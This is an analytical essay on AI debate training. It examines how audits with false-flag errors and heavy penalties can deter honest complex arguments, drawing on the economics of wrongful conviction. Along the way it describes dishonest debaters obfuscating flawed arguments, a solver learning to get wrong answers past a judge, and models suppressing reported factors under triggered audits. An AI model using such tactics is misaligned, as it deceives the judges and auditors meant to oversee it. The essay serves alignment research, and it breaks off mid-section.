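# Overdeterrence in AI debate: how audit errors limit the penalties that honest complex arguments can bear

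## Complex arguments, rare audits and heavy penalties in AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way of training models on questions that people cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and training rewards the winner. A known weakness is that a debater can argue for a false conclusion at such length, and hide the flaw so well, that its opponent cannot find it. One proposed fix is to audit a few arguments closely and impose a heavy penalty whenever an audit finds a flaw. But auditors sometimes condemn sound arguments, and a debater penalized heavily for their mistakes will learn to avoid all long arguments, including good ones. If losing those honest arguments does more harm than the penalty does good by preventing additional dishonest ones, the result is overdeterrence, a term from the economics of law.

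### How debate works as training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so any increase in one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. The debaters improve by playing against each other, much as Go programs did. After training, users can take the answer without holding a debate. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

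A weak judge can cope with a hard question because the debaters narrow it down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large software change. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The model traces the function through, and the opponent replies that a library call in the trace doesn't behave that way. The model cites the documentation, and the opponent answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number. The debate is "recursive" because each exchange narrows the argument to one disputed sub-claim, so the judge sees a single path through what may be an enormous tree of sub-claims.

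That only works if the objecting debater knows where to object. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number, and her count is wrong. Irving and colleagues have her also state the count for the lower half of the range, so the error must be in one half or the other. Bob names the half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Bob wins if he can tell at every split which half contains the error. The theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always can. With such debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is roughly everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

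Debate training has now shown some benefit with real models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution; the solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, closing roughly 45% of the gap to training on the true answers.

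In early runs, however, the critic's attacks grew longer and longer and it won on almost every problem, so the team limited critiques to 150 words or fewer and enforced the limit by subtracting points from the reward. Judge exploitation is still an open challenge, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Trainers can make a penalty in this kind of training as large as they like, because it is just a number subtracted from a score.

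### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what can go wrong because real debaters have limited computing power. The debaters and judges were people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. According to *Writeup*, an earlier account of the project, the goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the physics would still be hard for them.

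The dishonest debaters dodged questions, or made an ambiguous statement early and chose its meaning later, and the researchers changed the rules to block each tactic. One tactic survived the changes. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a great many steps, a few of which are wrong, so that neither side knows which. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

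Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that is known to be composite but that nobody is known to have factored. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater runs a standard test which shows that the number is composite, and supplies a proof that the test works: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about composites. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

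1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

At least one of these is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one for any X could factor RSA-2048. So the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater then says the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that this trick would probably fail in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that the proof is correct. The physics arguments offered the judge no similar clue.

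Their recipe for building obfuscated arguments is general and is clearest in pure logic. A debater starts with a false claim F, chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. If the debater splits each of them in a similar way, one of the four resulting claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks twenty at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. A sound argument of the same size always passes the same twenty checks. So in most debates, whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater trust a long argument and the other insist that it contains an error, and every step the judge checks is right.

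Honest arguments can share the features that might otherwise identify obfuscated ones. Both can be long and collapse if one step fails. Both can also differ from the reasoning by which anyone would actually reach the conclusion, since an honest expert who relies on trained intuition has to build a separate, longer argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of sub-questions for honest answers to their physics questions, and the trees already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the structure expanded. At the bottom of the trees, the two debaters' stated confidence differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

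This evidence comes from a small project with hand-built examples. The researchers could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, as far as they could tell. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically". Still, later work has taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and the newest protocols, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and from Li, Xun and colleagues (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026), restrict arguments that a small error could overturn.

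### Rare audits and large penalties

Another, blunter remedy is to have both sides write out their whole arguments and check every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to do this, nobody would need a clever debate. Checking every debate this way would take too much computing power, but an audit does it, or something close to it, for a fraction of them.

The case for rare audits comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats an offence as a choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. To a first approximation, the deterrent is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a larger fine costs society very little, so halving the probability and doubling the fine saves money. Becker concluded that, if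 offenders care only about the average outcome, the social loss is smallest when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the fine is high enough to make up for it.

He also saw reasons to stop short of that. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to the size of the fine, as offenders usually did in the data he cites on seven American felonies. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. Neither worry applies as readily to AI debate. A model trained to maximise its average reward is, at least in principle, closer to the theory's risk-neutral offender than most human offenders are, and an auditor model need not convict less often when penalties are harsh.

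*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to a pair of models, one that writes code and one that audits it. The auditor also responds to incentives, and a heavier penalty can weaken its reason to audit because there is less misconduct left to catch. A simpler case is enough here, in which auditors check a fixed share of debates and the debaters have learned that share.

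That share is the audit rate, q. An audit either passes an argument or flags it as flawed, in which case the debater receives a penalty S. The false-flag rate α is the probability that an audit of a sound argument flags it. The detection rate β is the probability that an audit of a flawed argument flags it. A perfect audit would have α = 0 and β = 1.

A debater always has something else it could say, and the best short, weak or evasive claim open to it is the simple alternative, which counts as zero. Measured against that, H is what the debater gains from a sound complex argument before any penalty, and D is what it gains from a flawed one. An audit then has four possible outcomes:

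| Argument | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | False flag: probability α, debater gets H − S | Correct pass: probability 1 − α, debater gets H |
| Flawed | Detection: probability β, debater gets D − S | Miss: probability 1 − β, debater gets D |

A debater who isn't audited keeps H or D in full, so the expected penalty on a flawed argument is qβS. As in Becker's trade, a larger penalty can therefore make up for fewer audits. Auditing one debate in a hundred with a penalty of 500 deters as much as auditing one in ten with a penalty of 50, at a tenth of the auditing cost.

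Becker's trade, as described so far, penalizes only offenders. In AI debate, a debater that argued soundly also incurs the penalty S whenever an auditor wrongly flags it, and the trainers lose something too. Agarwal and colleagues assign illustrative values to the outcomes from the trainers' side: 1.0 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, and −0.3 for a correct answer that the auditor flags. They intend these values more as a ranking than as measurements, and the ranking places a wrongly flagged correct answer below no answer.

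Audits are most useful on complex arguments, where auditors are also more likely to err. When an argument is short, the opponent can usually point to the bad step and the judge can check it. By the time a complex argument is audited, an opponent about as capable as its author has looked for a flaw and failed to locate one. The auditor doesn't know where to look and may have to judge steps that call for 99% confidence, and each added step is another chance to see a flaw that isn't there. One of the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew, for a puzzle about icebergs, shows how this could happen. It had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch worked down to the bottom. Their notes concede that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on node 9, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The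 tree's answer was right, but an auditor would have had good reason to flag the argument.

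## Why audits flag sound arguments, and long ones most

Whether an auditor should have flagged the iceberg tree depends on what counts as a flaw. The false-flag rate α has no definite value without a definition of "flaw" that settles cases like this.

### What counts as a false flag

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) scores each step of a solution 1 if it is correct, given the steps before it, and 0 if it isn't. The solution's score is the product of the step scores, so one incorrect step makes it 0. The rule doesn't specify how serious an error must be for a step to count as incorrect. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked experts with PhD-level training in mathematics to separate "fatal" errors, which break the argument as a whole, from "recoverable" ones, such as a notation slip or a gap that a line of justification would fill.

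An argument is sound if its conclusion is true and it contains no fatal error. A false flag is any flag on a sound argument, whatever the auditor's reason. An argument that reaches a true conclusion through a fatal error is still flawed, so a flag on it is correct.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how an auditor could flag a sound argument. Multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1. The result has a prime factor, which can't be on the list, because dividing by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list is complete. This version uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, but doesn't prove it. The lemma is true and a debater could prove it in two lines, so an auditor who flags the proof for this omission has made a false flag, though the flag would be correct if the lemma were false.

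The hard case is a true lemma that the debater can't prove with reasonable effort. The conclusion may well be true, but the debater hasn't really given an argument for it, so it seems right to call the gap fatal. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) draws roughly the same line, counting a skipped step that is hard to fill in as a real error. Trainers could instead require debaters to write out every lemma. The flag on Euclid's proof would then be correct by definition, but the trainers would still lose a good proof, and every argument would get longer.

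Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran an automatic checker on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. The checker found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held after revision. A trainer who heavily penalized every confirmed mistake would have penalized all 11 papers.

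### Where false flags come from

Some false flags are simple slips. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe a critic model checking a correct answer to a puzzle about grids of numbered colours. The critic worked out the right rule and the right row, but misread a 6 in the proposed answer as a 7 and called the answer wrong. Another critic traced a correct program by hand and forgot to update one variable. A fresh audit would probably get such cases right, so averaging over several audits helps.

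Averaging over runs does not remove errors that recur on every run. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged all 247 correct proofs wrong, citing errors that did not exist. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three ordinary checking pipelines kept flagging the same valid proofs across random samples, either for nonexistent gaps or for standard notation.

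Sometimes an error in the question misleads every auditor. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) was to prove an "if and only if" statement about minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight), but one direction of the statement was false. Model judges deducted marks from solvers who gave a counterexample, because those solvers had not proved the statement.

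An auditor's instructions can also lead it to flag sound arguments. According to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), models that have to explain and fix code tend to assume it has a defect, even when it is correct. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned for finding errors led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. This is worrying for AI debate because an auditor who reads the debate will have seen the opponent insist that there must be a mistake somewhere.

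Using different models as auditors helps less than one might hope. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading judge models are worth only about two independent votes.

An auditor may also flag a step because it can't follow it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), model judges rejected some correct programs for using elements that weren't visible in the code, although those elements were part of Java's standard library. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) let human graders abstain if they found a proof too complex or convoluted. An auditor that must either pass or flag a step doesn't have that option, and if it is looking for well-hidden flaws, it has some reason to suspect whatever it can't follow.

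Among strong models, the most common cause seems to be that the auditor treats a missing justification as an error, as in the Euclid example. Kong and colleagues classified the 95 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them, the model was too strict about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant notation. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found the same problem in a university course, where OpenAI's o3-mini deducted marks when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes also deducted marks when a solution differed a lot from the instructor's. The verifier in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected two valid solutions that used the same pattern of reasoning several times without spelling out the analogy.

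Telling auditors to forgive gaps isn't a safe fix. The automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) was often too lenient. It gave partial credit because it treated the flaw as "missing justification", when the proof relied on a false claim and its whole method failed.

Finally, an auditor and a debater can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. One proof in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* inverted the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A new checking agent flagged the proof because the problem's stated condition allows some of those entries to be zero. The human expert had accepted it because, by an unstated convention in the field, the entries are always positive.

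Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) met such disputes while collecting expert-checked solutions in medicine, Lojban (a constructed language) and other fields for *FindTheFlaws*. One Lojban expert objected to 18 questions because both answers offered broke a grammatical rule. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. On 97 of 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the answer key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. In such cases α depends on whose standard the trainers adopt, and a debater that doesn't know the standard can't reliably meet it.

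### How length multiplies the errors

Suppose an auditor checks all n steps of a sound argument and wrongly objects to each with probability ε, independently of the others. The argument passes only if every step passes, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. The false-flag rate is therefore

α(n) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Now suppose that one of the n steps is flawed and the auditor catches it with probability d. The argument escapes only if the auditor misses the flaw and also raises no false objection to the other n − 1 steps. The detection rate is

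β(n) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − ε)^(n−1).

With ε = 0.5% and d = 0.6, the two rates change with length as follows:

| Steps | False-flag rate α | Detection rate β | β/α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9% | 62% | 12.6 |
| 30 | 14% | 65% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 39% | 76% | 1.9 |
| 300 | 78% | 91% | 1.2 |

An auditor who correctly passes 99.5% of sound steps still flags 39% of sound 100-step arguments. Barnes and Christiano's honest trees for their physics puzzles would fall well past the second row of the table once fully expanded. The same auditor would flag a sound argument as large as their 1,024-claim obfuscated one more than 99% of the time.

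β rises with length because the auditor makes more false objections. At 100 steps it finds the real flaw 60% of the time, as it does at any length. In another 16% of cases, it misses the flaw and objects to a sound step instead. The gap β − α = (d − ε)(1 − ε)^(n−1) shrinks with every added step, from 57 points at 10 steps to 36 at 100. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a flaw in a 10-step argument but weak evidence in a 100-step one. As arguments get longer, a penalty that depends on flags will fall on honest and dishonest debaters at increasingly similar rates.

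An ε of 0.5% looks low compared with the error rates Recchia and colleagues found when experts judged arguments sentence by sentence in three subjects. Among correct sentences whose status the original reviewers agreed about, a Lojban expert wrongly flagged 1.2%, a lawyer 3.6%, and a majority vote of three clinicians 8.5%. The arguments ran to roughly 10 to 13 sentences, so if errors were independent, those rates would mean false flags on about 11% of sound arguments in Lojban, 38% in law and 62% in surgery. The samples were small, with 83 correct sentences in Lojban.

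Independence is the weakest assumption here. At the other extreme, if an auditor that objects to one step of an argument always objects to all of them, α equals ε at any length. For a case in between, suppose a tenth of sound arguments rely on a convention the auditor doesn't know, and it objects to 5% of the steps in those arguments and to none in the rest. The average ε is still 0.5%. At 10 steps α is 4.0%, not much below the figure under independence, but at 100 steps it is 9.9% instead of 39%, and it never exceeds 10%.

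Although the average is lower, the auditor flags 99% of 100-step arguments that use the unfamiliar convention, and a debater in training can learn which arguments those are. A second auditor with the same blind spot would flag them too.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that real errors do cluster in this way. They trained a verifier and tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen, where it rejected 18.6% of the valid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run did. If the runs had erred independently at that rate, this rule would have rejected about 81% of the valid proofs, but it rejected only 20.6%. So most of the errors came from particular proofs that the verifier kept rejecting, and very few from random variation between runs.

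Auditors could also avoid the effect of length by checking only k randomly chosen steps. Then α = 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which doesn't depend on n. But the sample contains the flawed step with probability only k/n, which scales down the gap between β and α by the same factor. Checking 10 steps out of 100 gives an α of 4.9% and a β of only 10.6%. For Barnes and Christiano's judge, who checks 20 claims out of 1,024, the rates are 9.5% and 10.6%, so the judge learns almost nothing from a flag. The recursive debates in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* are the extreme case of sampling, since people judge only the last sub-problem on a single branch, and the opponent of an obfuscated argument can't tell which branch to choose.

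There is little direct evidence on length. Mahinpei and colleagues compared o3-mini with graduate teaching assistants on 30 student answers to a five-part problem in which each part built on the earlier ones. The model and the assistants gave the same grade for solution quality on every answer to the first part, but on only 33% of answers to the last part. The assistants agreed with each other on 93% of answers to that last part. Not all the disagreements were false flags, because in many of them the model had found a real mistake and marked it more harshly. The later parts may also have been harder. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's false-flag rate rose from 21% over all their proofs to about 47% on a doctoral-level subset, but harder proofs aren't necessarily longer.

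Some evidence also counts against a simple effect of length. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, one family of problems had nearly the longest proofs in the collection, yet Llama 405b scored 70% on it and 21% on a family with shorter proofs. In the formula, ε depends on the kind of step, so a long chain of routine steps may be safer than a short chain of unusual ones.

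### Measured error rates

Studies of auditors often report accuracy alone, which mixes false flags with missed flaws. The ones below allow the two to be separated.

| Study | Auditor and material | Sound work flagged (α) | Flawed work flagged (β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recchia and colleagues | Human programmers, Python programs | 0.9% | 98% |
| Recchia and colleagues | One clinician, medical answers | 8% | 44% |
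| Recchia and colleagues | o3-mini, medical answers | 0% | 78% |
| Recchia and colleagues | o3-mini, graduate-level science | 44.5% | 96% |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 at highest effort, advanced proofs | 21% | 73% |
| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, advanced proofs | 4% | 38% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash alone, grid puzzles | 17% | 64% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash after a debate, grid puzzles | 0% | 78% |

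In Recchia and colleagues' tests, auditors saw a question with a full solution and judged whether the solution was correct. For the science questions, experts had reviewed the correct solutions and edited most of the flawed ones to fool non-experts. o3-mini rejected none of the correct medical answers but nearly half of the correct science solutions, so a trainer can't measure α on one kind of argument and use it to set penalties for another. Human experts rejected between about 1% and 9% of correct work across the subjects, although the clinicians, who reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, missed more than half of the flawed medical answers.

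Models also flagged flawed work for the wrong reasons, as the formula for β predicts. o3-mini flagged 96% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only 62%. When Kong and colleagues required the auditor's explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73% to 55%.

Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 888 expert-labelled proofs. The three most lenient models passed about 95% of the valid proofs but also more than 60% of the invalid ones, while the three that caught the most flaws rejected just over a fifth of the valid proofs. More capable models weren't reliably better on both counts. On a set of doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs were clearly better at rejecting invalid ones, but if anything somewhat worse at accepting valid ones. With only 11 models, the worse performance on valid proofs could be chance, but the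 results give no reason to expect that false flags will disappear as auditors improve.

Nie and colleagues capped the share of valid proofs that an auditor may reject and measured how many invalid ones it could then catch. They deliberately chose fairly weak auditors to imitate problems beyond the auditor's ability, as in AI debate. With the cap at 5%, a single verdict from the model gpt-oss-120b was too error-prone to use on two of the three test sets. Pooling 16 verdicts met the cap but caught only 38% of the invalid proofs on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and 36% on research-level problems. Pooling more than 16 brought little further gain.

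In their own method, one model proposes specific errors and another, which they trained for the job, checks each one. The method caught 90% and 62% at the same limit. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers set the cut-off on the same proofs they used for the test.

Elasky and colleagues' study is the closest to AI debate. A stronger model answered programming problems or grid puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was right. On the puzzles, judges who saw only the answer rejected many correct ones (17% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35% for Claude Opus 4.5). After a debate, they rejected almost none. This is encouraging, but the critic was free to agree with the answer and usually did when it was right. An auditor checking a sound complex argument may not get this help, because an opponent rewarded for winning has an incentive to keep claiming that the argument contains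 a mistake.

Tests with human judges of debates are harder to convert into α and β. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, lay judges chose between a true and a false claim about little-known science or technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Every wrong choice both rejects a true claim and accepts a false one, so the test gives a single error rate, about 42%, instead of separate values for α and β. The same study gives more evidence that auditors share errors. Discussion among seven judges from a mix of models raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, while discussion among seven copies of one model didn't help.

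These rates depend on accurate labels, and some apparent false flags turn out to be correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports a rereading of the "valid" proofs that GPT-5 mini and stronger models had rejected. Most contained critical errors that the human annotators had missed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested mathematical statements translated into formal language. On one dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and all 41 had real defects. The published α of a strong auditor may therefore be too high. Labelling errors don't account for all the false flags, though. The same rereading found that smaller models produced many unwarranted rejections, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections to excessive strictness after experts had examined each proof in full.

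Elasky and colleagues consider false rejections the less serious error in training. They argue that wrongly accepting an answer teaches a model that bad reasoning is rewarded, while false rejections "only withhold reward from good answers". This argument is reasonable when the model's lowest possible reward is zero. But with a heavy audit penalty, a debater whose sound argument is falsely flagged receives H − S, which can be far less than it would have received for saying nothing of substance.

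## What wrongful conviction does to incentives

A debater penalised for a sound argument is much like an innocent person convicted by a court. Economists of law generally hold that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting the guilty.

Someone tempted to commit a crime compares the payoff from the crime with that from staying honest. If courts sometimes convict innocent people, honest people also face an expected punishment, so what deters them from crime is only the additional punishment they would expect if guilty. In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004; journal version 2006), Lando quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's version of the argument: "greater accuracy in the determination of guilt increases the returns to being innocent".

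*Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives the example of a court that convicts half of all offenders and fines them $50. The expected fine is $25, so crime pays only for people who would gain more than that. If the court also convicts one innocent person in ten, an innocent person's expected fine is $5. Committing the crime then adds only $20 to the expected fine, so crime pays for anyone who would gain more than $20. The threshold would also be $20 if the court convicted 40% of offenders and no innocent people. In general, a court that convicts the guilty with probability β and the innocent with probability α, and imposes a fine s, deters anyone whose gain is below (β − α)s. An extra percentage point of wrongful acquittals therefore lowers the threshold as much as an extra percentage point of wrongful convictions, a result that goes back to a 1986 paper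 by the economist Ivan Png.

A debater choosing between a flawed complex argument and a sound one faces an expected audit penalty of qβS for the flawed argument and qαS for the sound one. The net deterrent is therefore q(β − α)S, so wrongful convictions dilute it by qαS. With the earlier auditor, who wrongly objects to 0.5% of sound steps, auditing one debate in ten with a penalty of 50 gives a net deterrent of about 2.8 for a 10-step argument but only 1.8 for a 100-step one.

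This account assumes that the person has only two options, that only honest people risk a mistaken conviction, that courts examine honest and dishonest people equally often, and that everyone cares only about average payoffs. Economists have questioned each assumption, and some fit AI debate better than others.

### Convicting the wrong person

Lando's main objection is that courts make two different kinds of mistake. Suppose someone is thinking of robbing a bank. If they don't rob it, there is no robbery for a court to convict them of. They might still be convicted of a robbery that somebody else committed, but they would face that risk even if they robbed this bank. The risk therefore lowers the payoffs from crime and honesty equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. In the dollar example, offenders would face an expected fine of $30 and honest people one of $5, so the difference,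 which sets the threshold, would stay at $25.

Lando calls this a mistake about identity. In a mistake about the act, the court has the right person but misjudges what they did, for example because a speed camera reads too high. He accepts the conventional result for mistakes about the act, provided the person has only two options.

Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, the chance that an offender is rightly convicted falls from 50% to 40%, which brings the threshold back down to $20. In their equations, every mistake of identity frees one offender.

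How much a mistake of identity weakens deterrence depends on how often the police would otherwise have caught the real offender. Lando had already roughly estimated that even if one crime in ten ended with the wrong person convicted, and avoiding those mistakes led the police to the real offender 30% of the time, an offender's chance of punishment would rise by only three percentage points. He also points out that police may drop a case after an acquittal, and that officers who stop working on one case move on to others. Since many crimes go unsolved anyway, his estimate seems more realistic than assuming that every wrongful conviction lets a real offender escape punishment he would otherwise have received. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, still hold that mistakes of identity do not in themselves lower deterrence.

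AI debate mostly avoids this dispute. The transcript shows which debater made each argument, so an auditor who flags a sound argument has made a mistake about the act, and the conventional formula applies. Something like a mistake of identity would arise if trainers deducted S from both debaters whenever an audit found a flaw in the transcript. Each debater would then lose S for its opponent's flaws whatever it wrote, so those deductions wouldn't affect its choice of argument.

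### Who gets audited

Lando and Mungan raise a different problem, which does matter for debate. A court's error rates apply only to cases that reach court. For many offences, a case begins only after somebody has been harmed, and lawful acts rarely or never cause harm. A person who acts lawfully then has little reason to worry about the court's rate of false convictions, because they will seldom be in court.

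In debate, how much false flags weaken deterrence depends on how trainers choose which arguments to audit. Random audits reach sound and flawed arguments equally often, so false flags have their full effect. Trainers might instead audit an argument when the opponent challenges it. If they audit a share q_F of flawed arguments and q_S of sound ones, the net deterrent is (q_Fβ − q_Sα)S. The table applies this formula to 100-step arguments with the same auditor (α = 39%, β = 76%) and a penalty of 50. If sound and flawed arguments are equally common, all three policies need the same number of audits.

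| Audits | Flawed arguments audited | Sound arguments audited | Expected penalty, flawed | Expected penalty, sound | Net deterrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Triggered, mostly on flawed arguments | 15% | 5% | 5.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Triggered, mostly on sound arguments | 5% | 15% | 1.9 | 3.0 | −1.1 |

Challenges could plausibly produce any of these rows. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false, so its challenge would give the trainers some information. But if debaters lose nothing by challenging and sometimes win debates that way, a debater trained to win will challenge every long argument, and the audits will be close to random again. The last row would result if dishonest debaters, who have no good reply to a sound argument, challenged more often than honest ones, because the penalty would then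 fall more heavily on sound arguments than on flawed ones.

Triggered audits can also change what a debater is willing to say. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models chose how to report the factors behind their answers, knowing that an auditor might check the report. They overwhelmingly chose to report truthfully when the chance of an audit didn't depend on the report, and to suppress the factors when it did. The models were shown the expected payoff of each option, so the result is better evidence about the incentive than about how models behave when they aren't shown the payoffs.

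### Driving people out of useful activity

So far, the only alternative to committing a crime has been an honest act that is open to everyone. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), Kaplow argues that this leaves out a central harm of mistaken punishment: people give up useful activities. A firm may avoid promotional pricing in case a court mistakes it for an attack on competitors, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a mistaken malpractice verdict.

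In Kaplow's model, some people can commit a harmful act and others can do a useful one. Either group can also do nothing, which has a value of zero. The authorities scrutinize a fixed fraction of acts, and courts punish harmful acts more often than useful ones. People in each group act if their gain from the act available to them exceeds the expected punishment for that act.

For a debater, choosing the simple alternative is the equivalent of doing nothing. A flawed complex argument beats the simple alternative if D > qβS, and a sound one beats it if H > qαS. Neither condition contains the difference β − α, which was all that mattered before.

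The effect of false flags depends on which arguments a debater is choosing between. If it is choosing between a flawed complex argument and a sound one, false flags make the flawed argument relatively more attractive, which is dilution. If it is choosing between a sound complex argument and the simple alternative, they push it towards the simple alternative, which is chilling. If it is choosing between a flawed complex argument and the simple alternative, they have no effect.

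Kaplow rules out cases in which one person has all three options at once, which he says would complicate the model without changing its results qualitatively. A debater usually does have all three. Suppose it gains 1.5 from a sound 100-step argument and 3 from a flawed one, again with one debate in ten audited and a penalty of 50. After expected penalties, the sound argument is worth about −0.5 and the flawed one −0.8. The penalty makes the sound argument the better of the two, but the debater makes neither because the simple alternative is worth 0.

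Chilling also changes how an authority should set its rules. If the only concern is deterrence, Kaplow shows that courts should relax the evidence they require until the last extra percentage point of guilty people convicted comes with an extra point of innocent people. The size of the harm doesn't matter, because both errors affect the same choice. Once useful activity is at stake, the best rule satisfies

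f_H(b_H)(h − b_H) = γ p_B′ f_B(b_B) b_B.

The left side is the gain from slightly more deterrence. It multiplies the density of people just willing to commit the harmful act by h − b_H, the harm each would cause minus the private benefit each would give up. The right side is the loss from slightly more chilling. It multiplies together the density of people just willing to do the useful act, the benefit b_B each gives up, how common useful opportunities are relative to harmful ones (γ), and how fast false punishments rise as correct ones do (p_B′). An authority therefore has to know the harm the offence does and the good that honest people would otherwise do, neither of which appeared in the simpler rule.

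The chilling effect can be worse when people act on knowledge they can't prove they had. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) models people who choose between a risky project and a safe one, partly using information that a court can't verify. Punishing people for harmful projects deters bad ones but also discourages everyone from using the unverifiable information. An expert debater whose best reason for a step is trained intuition has the same problem, because the auditor sees only what the debater could write down.

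### When a penalty overdeters

It is usually worth losing some sound arguments to deter flawed ones. Overdeterrence begins only when raising the penalty further loses more value in sound arguments than it saves by preventing flawed ones.

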